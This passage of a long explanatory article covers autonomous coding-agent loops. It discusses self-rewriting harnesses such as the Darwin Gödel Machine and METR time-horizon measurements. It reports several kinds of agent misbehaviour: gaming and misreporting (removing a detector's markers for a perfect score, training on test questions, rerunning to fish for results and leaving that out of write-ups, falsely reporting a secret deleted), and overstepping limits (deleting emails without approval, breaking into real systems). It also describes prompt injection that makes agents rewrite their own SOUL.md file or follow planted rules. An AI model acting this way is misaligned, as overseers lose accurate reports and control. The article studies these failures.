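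The published designs have good checks but few automatic triggers, while the GitHub projects have automatic triggers but little stored state. This difference comes partly from how the researchers chose their samples. Lulla and colleagues searched for triggers, so they could hardly have found loops that people start by hand. The Loop Library contains recipes that people thought worth sharing, and nobody knows how often anyone runs them. Macedo classified the entries alone, and another reader might have sorted some of them differently.

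Public repositories also leave out a lot. A developer who types `/loop` or schedules an agent on a laptop leaves no trace in the project. The search covered only the main branch, but at least one project stored its notes elsewhere, and others may too. A file can list a spending limit without showing whether any software enforced it, and projects rarely publish what a loop cost. Lulla and colleagues didn't inspect a sample of the projects where their search found nothing, so they can't estimate how many loops it missed.

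The boldest claims come from sources that such a search can't cover. An engineer at the payments company Stripe said on a podcast that its internal agents write about 1,300 pull requests a week, and Osmani reported that Mozilla had used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in one month. Lulla and colleagues know of no published data behind either number. They have designed an experiment that will run agents on the same software problems with and without an explicit goal, but haven't carried it out yet.

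## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, tools and code

In the test-repair loop, each new agent read in the state file what earlier ones had tried, but the agent itself stayed the same. Suppose the last agent had also added a line to the instructions that every later run loads: "If a test fails only at night, set the clock before running it." Every later repair agent would then work a little differently. Agents can change their later runs by editing their notes, tools, instructions or harness code, and developers can also train a model on its own outputs.

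*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts such systems by what changes. The table shows the share of problems that five of them solved before and after the change. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have filtered to remove unsolvable tasks:

| What changes | System | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | MemCoder | 68.4 | 77.8 |
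| Tools | Live-SWE-agent | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Harness | HarnessFix | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Agent code | Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Model weights | Agent-RLVR | 9.4 | 22.4 |

The rows can't show which kind of change works best, because the systems started from very different levels and some attempted only part of the test set.

### Notes, tools and standing instructions

The smallest change an agent can make is to write itself a note. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent criticises its failed attempt and uses the criticism in its next one. For example, an agent that ran out of steps while looking for a lamp might write that it should check the shelves before opening drawers. The model and its tools stay the same, so the note helps only if it is right and the model follows it.

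Voyager, also from 2023, played Minecraft through a text interface and wrote small scripts that it saved for later use. Once an agent has a working script for making a pickaxe, a script for mining iron can call it in one line. A saved script does the same thing every time, whereas a model may overlook a note. But a bug in the pickaxe script also affects every script that calls it. Among current coding agents, Live-SWE-agent also writes new tools while working on a problem, and Barbaste and colleagues found that agents had written some of the skill files in the harnesses they examined.

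OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in ordinary text files, which the agent loads each time it wakes and can also edit. According to Lewis, `SOUL.md` describes the agent's character, `MEMORY.md` holds a compressed history, and `HEARTBEAT.md` wakes the agent on a schedule. Compressing the history leaves more of the context window for the task, and the agent often does it itself.

Lewis warns that prompt injection can lead an agent to edit its own `SOUL.md` file. The agent would then reload the attacker's text every time it started, long after the original message was gone. Lewis also found posts on Moltbook, a social platform for agents, in which agents proposed checking the origin of a skill or memory through the chain of sources that passed it on. They adapted the idea from Islamic scholarship, where a saying comes with the chain of people who transmitted it.

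An agent can edit `SOUL.md` every day without anyone knowing whether the edits help. But researchers who let agents rewrite their own harness code usually measure how well each new version performs.

### Rewriting a harness, step by step

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a language model agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a change helps.

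They began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple harness. It had a shell and a file editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds like this:

1. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
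3. The chosen agent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
5. The program discards agents that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, even if they scored lower than their parents.

The program picks agents at random, with weights that favour high scores and few offspring. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, its weight is

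1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the program is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives unpromising versions a chance to produce better ones. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

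One successful change let the file editor replace a chosen piece of text instead of the whole file. Another made the agent start again, up to three times in all, if its solution was empty or changed only test files.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenHands, the best open-source harness built by people at the time, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model.

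Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, produced a less portable harness. It raised the score of o3-mini, the model used for testing in that run, from 14.2% to 30.7%, but raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each.

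Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, ran a similar loop, called SICA, in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. They ranked agents by a score that gave half its weight to test results and a quarter each to cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose unevenly from 17 to 51%, with a peak of 53% one round before the end. Three consecutive versions near the end scored 44, 27 and 53%.

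Scores in 2026 are much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Liu et al., 2026) reports 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Barbaste and colleagues describe another system that started with only a shell and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Its new harness also worked with other model families. The gains came from changes to tools, long-term memory and the code between model and tools, while changing the system prompt alone did not produce them.

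Better models probably account for much of the rise since 2025. Barbaste and colleagues point out that the reported results for Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines, are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times larger. A harness that rewrites itself has less to fix when the model is strong.

### A perfect score without solving the problem

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case, it produced a log showing that all the unit tests had passed, though they had never run. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

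Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their software added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2.0 for avoiding such imitations and using real tools.

One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, by removing the code that wrote the markers. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code from it. Such cheating was more common when they didn't hide that code. They caught this case because the archive keeps every change.

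### Why the test has to come from outside

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to itself, of which 30 would help. If it also judges them, and approves 90% of the helpful changes and 80% of the rest, it keeps 27 helpful changes and 56 unhelpful ones. An outside test that approved the same 27 but only 10% of the rest would let through seven unhelpful changes. Without the outside test, the loop selects for whatever the agent approves of, and the agent can change its own approval standards. If a rewrite makes the reviewing step more lenient, the next review will be easier to pass.

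The ReAct experiments gave early evidence that outside feedback corrects some errors but not others. When the model could search Wikipedia, none of the sampled failures came from invented facts, but some still came from bad reasoning.

In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA on difficult mathematics and science questions. The agent added several components to its harness, including two that checked its mathematics, but its average score hardly improved. The whole agent averaged 76%, while the o3-mini model, which did much of the reasoning, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself at high effort. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added steps interrupted reasoning the model had already learned to do well. Other components changed too, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-checking.

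*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) reports a clearer failure in software that agents developed largely by themselves. One agent wrote a feature and 38 unit tests for it, and all the tests passed although the feature did not work at all. An agent that misunderstands what a feature should do can repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests. Roy's system therefore uses the product as a customer would and checks the actual result, such as whether a balance changed. A fresh agent with no knowledge of the code does the final check. Roy reports more than 1,094 accepted changes with no regressions, but this means only that the system's tests found none.

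Newer models are getting better at learning from outside feedback. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Ou later found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The feedback came from the games rather than from the models, so the result doesn't show that these models can find their own mistakes without help.

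An outside test also has to be inaccessible to the agent. AIDE², another self-rewriting system, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a change only after an evaluation that the agent can't see. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, the model that proposed improvements could read the official tests for the task the agent had failed, so a proposal could in principle have included the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and found no sign of this.

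### Training a model on its own outputs

Rewriting the harness doesn't change the model's weights, the values set during training. Developers can read the new code, undo it or use it with another model. Training changes the weights, which are much harder to inspect, but it can give the model abilities it couldn't have shown before with any harness.

Coding models can learn by trial and error, much as the AppWorld agent did. Agent-RLVR gives the model guidance after a failed attempt, lets it try again and trains it on the results. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* also lists systems that use self-play, in which a model generates its own practice material. One of them, SSR, gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Another, Sol-Ver, rose from 18.2% to 27.2% on a test of programming puzzles.

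People designed all of these training methods, and an agent would have to do that work too for the loop to close completely. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents train other language models. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while human teams had reached 51.1% with the same models. Agents were catching up fast, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 9.9% in September 2025. Some agents cheated by training the models on the test questions.

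### Do the gains compound?

Self-improvement compounds if each gain makes the next one easier, but fixed weights limit how far it can go. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks with the best possible harness, and each rewrite of the harness closes a third of the remaining gap. Starting from 20%, its score would rise to 33, 42, 48 and then 52%, gaining less each time. If the agent also got better at rewriting, it would approach 60% sooner, but it could not exceed 60% without a better model.

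The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that better agents do make better rewrites. Zhang and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked one part of the design:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The best agent always makes the next change | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0 | 14.0 |

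When the original agent made every change and was not itself improved, the SWE-bench score still rose from 20.0 to 39.0%, so ordinary trial and error could account for 19 of the 30 points gained in the full run. Letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points, but the full run also cost more than twice as much. The program that chose which agents to modify never changed.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the two abilities often don't match. Their system estimates an agent's promise from how well its descendants perform, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). If a high score is a poor guide to future improvement, a rising score is weak evidence that self-improvement is compounding.

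Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested the harder step of improving how models learn. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In this recent method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper that introduced it.

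Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for time and excluding gains from breaking the rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A self-improvement loop that relied on such write-ups would have counted both methods as progress.

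Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried and gave up. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Still, this was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

The best counterevidence comes from tasks with a clear score. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at improving a harness for automated research. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, such as training length, but Fable contributed new ideas.

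In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one engineering task, and people worked alongside the model throughout.

Research also involves choosing questions, interpreting results and dropping ideas that don't work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found that agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts. If engineering takes half of a project's time, making it 1.8 times faster makes the whole project about 1.3 times faster, and even instant engineering would only double the speed. For the gains to compound much further, agents would have to get better at the rest of the work too.

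## How long unsupervised loops succeed and how they fail

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a job of 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000.

Now add a verifier that catches 90% of errors before they do harm, and let the agent retry the step once. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the verifier catches the error and the retry is right:

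0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891

The chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 90%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 rises to about 34%.

These figures assume that every step matters and that errors occur independently at a constant rate. The second calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Real loops can do better than these figures because many wrong steps do no harm. When the shop's agent queried a database column that didn't exist, for example, it needed one extra turn. Loops can also do worse, because a model that has misunderstood a step will often misunderstand it again. If half of the caught errors recur on the retry, the 90% falls to 58%.

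The same arithmetic shows why small gains in accuracy matter for long jobs, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 690, although a test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point.

### METR's time horizon

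The research nonprofit METR measures whole tasks instead of steps. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written like this:

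p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which that chance is one half.

The horizon is different from the time an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without doing a long task, for example by solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems.

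An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so the horizon is not a safe length of time to leave it alone. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Zhu and Cai add that the test tasks are comparatively clean. METR also compares agents with people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take a freelancer two hours but someone who knew the code much less.

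METR's figures show that GPT-5's failures cluster on particular tasks rather than occurring independently on each attempt. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so retrying helps only with the remaining third.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives the first three estimates below. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the last.

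| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

The intervals widen because METR ran short of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell from the data at what task length the model's success rate would fall to half. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

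On 20 November, METR published results from a set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. A work week is well above 16 hours. The May warning was about the older tasks, but the figure is still rough because METR has mostly estimated the human times for the new ones.

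The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

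However, the same proportional increase in the horizon can be much harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it tenfold again, to five hours.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Screen agents have improved a great deal since then. METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

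### Work that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, including animated videos, architectural plans and small games. Evaluators compare an agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

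Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, the best score by November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

So a client who handed everything to Fable 5.2 would get acceptable work about two times in five, and someone would still have to check every delivery to find the acceptable ones. The index also leaves out projects that require talking with the client, where an agent could ask what the client wants but could also misunderstand the answer.

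### A compiler and a browser

In early 2026, two companies let groups of agents work on large programs for a week or more. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes the better documented project. Carlini put 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in separate containers, each in an endless loop like Huntley's, and told them to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that the others wouldn't work on the same task.

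Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler can build Linux for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections Carlini tried.

Carlini didn't supervise individual changes, but he put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He also stepped in when they got stuck on Linux. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, which left each agent a different set to check for faults.

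The finished compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Near the end of development, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had agents try to build a web browser. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that they ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. At first, Cursor had given all agents the same role and let them coordinate through a shared file, but twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent so long waiting for one another. Cursor then split them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The report gives no cost in dollars but says the experiments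 used trillions of tokens.

Developers who downloaded the browser's code found that it did not compile. They also objected to the claim that agents had built it from scratch, since it used existing libraries for some parts. Cursor fixed the build within days. Willison tried the fixed version and found that it displayed real pages legibly, with obvious glitches.

The compiler was the easier project to run unsupervised because C has decades of published tests and GCC can provide the correct output for almost any program. Agents have no comparable reference for checking whether a web page looks right, and Cursor evidently published its code without an effective check that it would build.

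### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, a model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and turn 100 was no harder than turn 1. If errors were independent, accuracy per turn should have stayed level, but it fell for most models.

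To find the cause, the researchers edited the transcripts so that earlier turns contained wrong answers at various rates, then measured accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the transcript contained, the more often the model made a new one. This makes sense for a program that continues text, because a page of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models generally handled long transcripts better, but they were just as susceptible to this effect.

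Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn when it reasoned this way. Nearly all current agents reason like this, so the effect is probably weaker in them than in the models of early 2025. The task was also very simple, and a wrong diagnosis of a bug may be harder to recover from than a wrong sum.

A fresh start removes the old transcript, which is one more reason Huntley's loop works. But each new agent then reads a state file, and if that file wrongly lists a slow database as the cause of the test failure, every later agent will start from that mistake.

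### Lost details and drifting goals

A model can also fail when its input is too long, even if all the text is correct. In *Context Rot*, the database company Chroma (2025) gave 18 models simple tasks, such as finding a fact or copying a row of words, and lengthened the input without making the tasks harder. Accuracy fell as the input grew, even when it fit easily within the models' context windows.

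Harnesses often summarise the older part of the context window as it fills up, a step called compaction. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent platform OpenClaw prompts the agent to save whatever is important before compaction. The agent has to guess what will matter later, as a model does when it describes an image.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails without permission. She had told it to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. She had to run to her computer to stop the agent. A limit enforced by the harness would have stayed in force after compaction because, unlike her instruction, it would not have depended on the text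 in the context.

Agents can also drift from a goal while the instruction is still in the context window. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio, giving them one goal at the start and then pressuring them towards a competing one. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted at least a little. Drift grew along with the models' tendency to continue patterns in their context. After an agent has pursued profit for hours, its context contains a long record of that behaviour and only one line telling it to do something else.

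Cursor met the same problem in its browser project and still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

### Bad work that passes the check

If a verifier lets bad work through, the next run builds on it. For code, the usual check is whether it passes the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes they reviewed that had passed SWE-bench's tests, often for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Such a change may do what the tests require and still make the code harder to maintain. A loop that merged every change that passed would also keep changes that maintainers would reject, and after a hundred rounds the project would be full of them.

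Agents sometimes go further and exploit the check. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), the software trainer Jason Gorman lists some of the methods: deleting failing tests, leaving tests out of the build, and writing the expected answer directly into the code. METR uses language models and keywords to search its own test runs for such cheating, and several people then review each suspicious run, which few companies would do for a nightly repair loop.

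An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. Shapira and colleagues document several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the sensitive information was gone. The agent lost its own access to email, and its owner could easily have believed that the secret was safe.

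### Two agents and nine days of messages

Shapira and colleagues found these cases by running six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, belonged to a group chat, and had unrestricted shell access. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

In one case, two of the agents exchanged messages for at least nine days. Each message triggered a run of the other agent, whose reply triggered a run of the first. Every run ended normally, so a limit on the number of turns per run would have changed nothing. Neither agent's harness had a stop condition for the exchange as a whole. A cap on messages per conversation would have ended it, as would a rule that an agent must have a reason to respond beyond having received a reply.

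The same agents showed surprisingly little initiative elsewhere. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist that the agent can write itself, so an agent could pursue a goal for weeks. The agents in the study rarely did this, and kept asking people for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Software bugs explain part of this, because scheduled tasks often failed to start, but the researchers saw no change after an update fixed some of the bugs.

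The study was exploratory, and its participants were trying to find failures. It shows that these failures can happen in a realistic installation, but not how often they happen to ordinary users.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

Every email, web page or bug report that a loop reads is an opening for prompt injection, because other people wrote it. Suppose the supplier's email about the late mugs also contains a request for any AI assistant to forward the shop's customer list. In a chat, the owner might notice that the next action made no sense, but nobody is watching when an outer loop runs at night.

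The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to read a planted instruction that works. If one message in 10,000 contained such an instruction, an agent that read 100 messages a day would have a 97% chance of reading at least one within a year. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical, and an attacker could raise it by sending more messages.

A planted instruction can also outlast the message that carried it, as Lewis warned about `SOUL.md`. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, someone persuaded an agent he did not own to write rules for its chat server with him. The rules were in an online document that he could edit, and the agent kept a link to it in its memory file. He later added new rules, and the agent followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server.

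Not every attempt succeeded. When the researchers broadcast a malicious instruction to agents, the agents identified it as a violation of their policies. But an attacker can try again with different wording, so limiting what a redirected agent can do is a more dependable protection. If the run that reads the shop's email has no access to customer data and can only put its replies in the outbox, it can do little harm even if it follows the sentence in the supplier's message.

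### Real systems that models took for simulated ones

Some incidents in 2026 happened without an outsider planting anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

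These models had access to systems that nobody had meant to give them, and they had the skill to use it. They weren't authorized to do so, because the systems' owners had never agreed to a test. A false statement that everything was simulated was treated as permission.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it, and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) instead attribute this year's hacking incidents to inadequate security. They argue that talk of models running amok shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

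The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A test environment with no route to the internet would have prevented all four break-ins, whatever the models did, and providing one was the company's job. But we would also expect a person hired to test a simulated network to stop and ask if they kept finding signs of a real company. A verifier that checks only whether the model got into its target would miss this failure, because the task was to break in.

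### Can anyone leave an agent alone for days?

Gorman thinks reliable long runs are highly improbable, and that many people who believe they have achieved one haven't looked closely at the result. He says these runs break down through "silent failing", in which the agent fails at one task, doesn't detect the failure, and carries the error into the tasks that depend on it. He cites the compiler and the browser as examples and says neither worked.

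This criticism is right about the browser as Cursor first published it, but too harsh on the compiler, which met its stated goal of building Linux and whose defects Carlini listed himself. Gorman's stronger point is that he knows of no corroborated case of *reliable* long autonomy. One compiler doesn't show reliability, and nobody has reported how often such projects succeed.

The investor and author Ramez Naam disputes the measurements in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside the two companies, he calculates that agents reach 80% success there only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as high.

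Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He derived his higher figures from scores on an index of many benchmarks, which may not be the ideal basis, and METR did not measure them. Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, for instance because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon covers only very short tasks.

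Agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If agents made errors at a constant rate, one with 80% success at 16 minutes would succeed on only about 8% of three-hour tasks. The 46% and 80% figures may not cover exactly the same work, but that wouldn't easily explain such a wide gap. Many of the failures probably come from tasks that the agents can't do at any length, and fewer from mistakes that pile up over time. The kind of work certainly matters, since the agents passed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

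OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It stated in September that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with Naam's figures, because a system can complete some tasks of several days and still fail a fifth of the 16-minute ones. A researcher directing the system can also choose its tasks and discard its failures, whereas an unsupervised loop has nobody to do this.

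An older complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and sceptics have to consider how quickly such figures go out of date. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

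Models still do badly on the tasks in METR's November set that test judgement. They had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with work that METR rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its staff's real tasks and found that none met the standard it sets for employees.

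Work of this kind also has no quick, repeatable check like a failing test. A researcher has to read each new evaluation to judge whether it is any good, so the loop needs supervision after every round.
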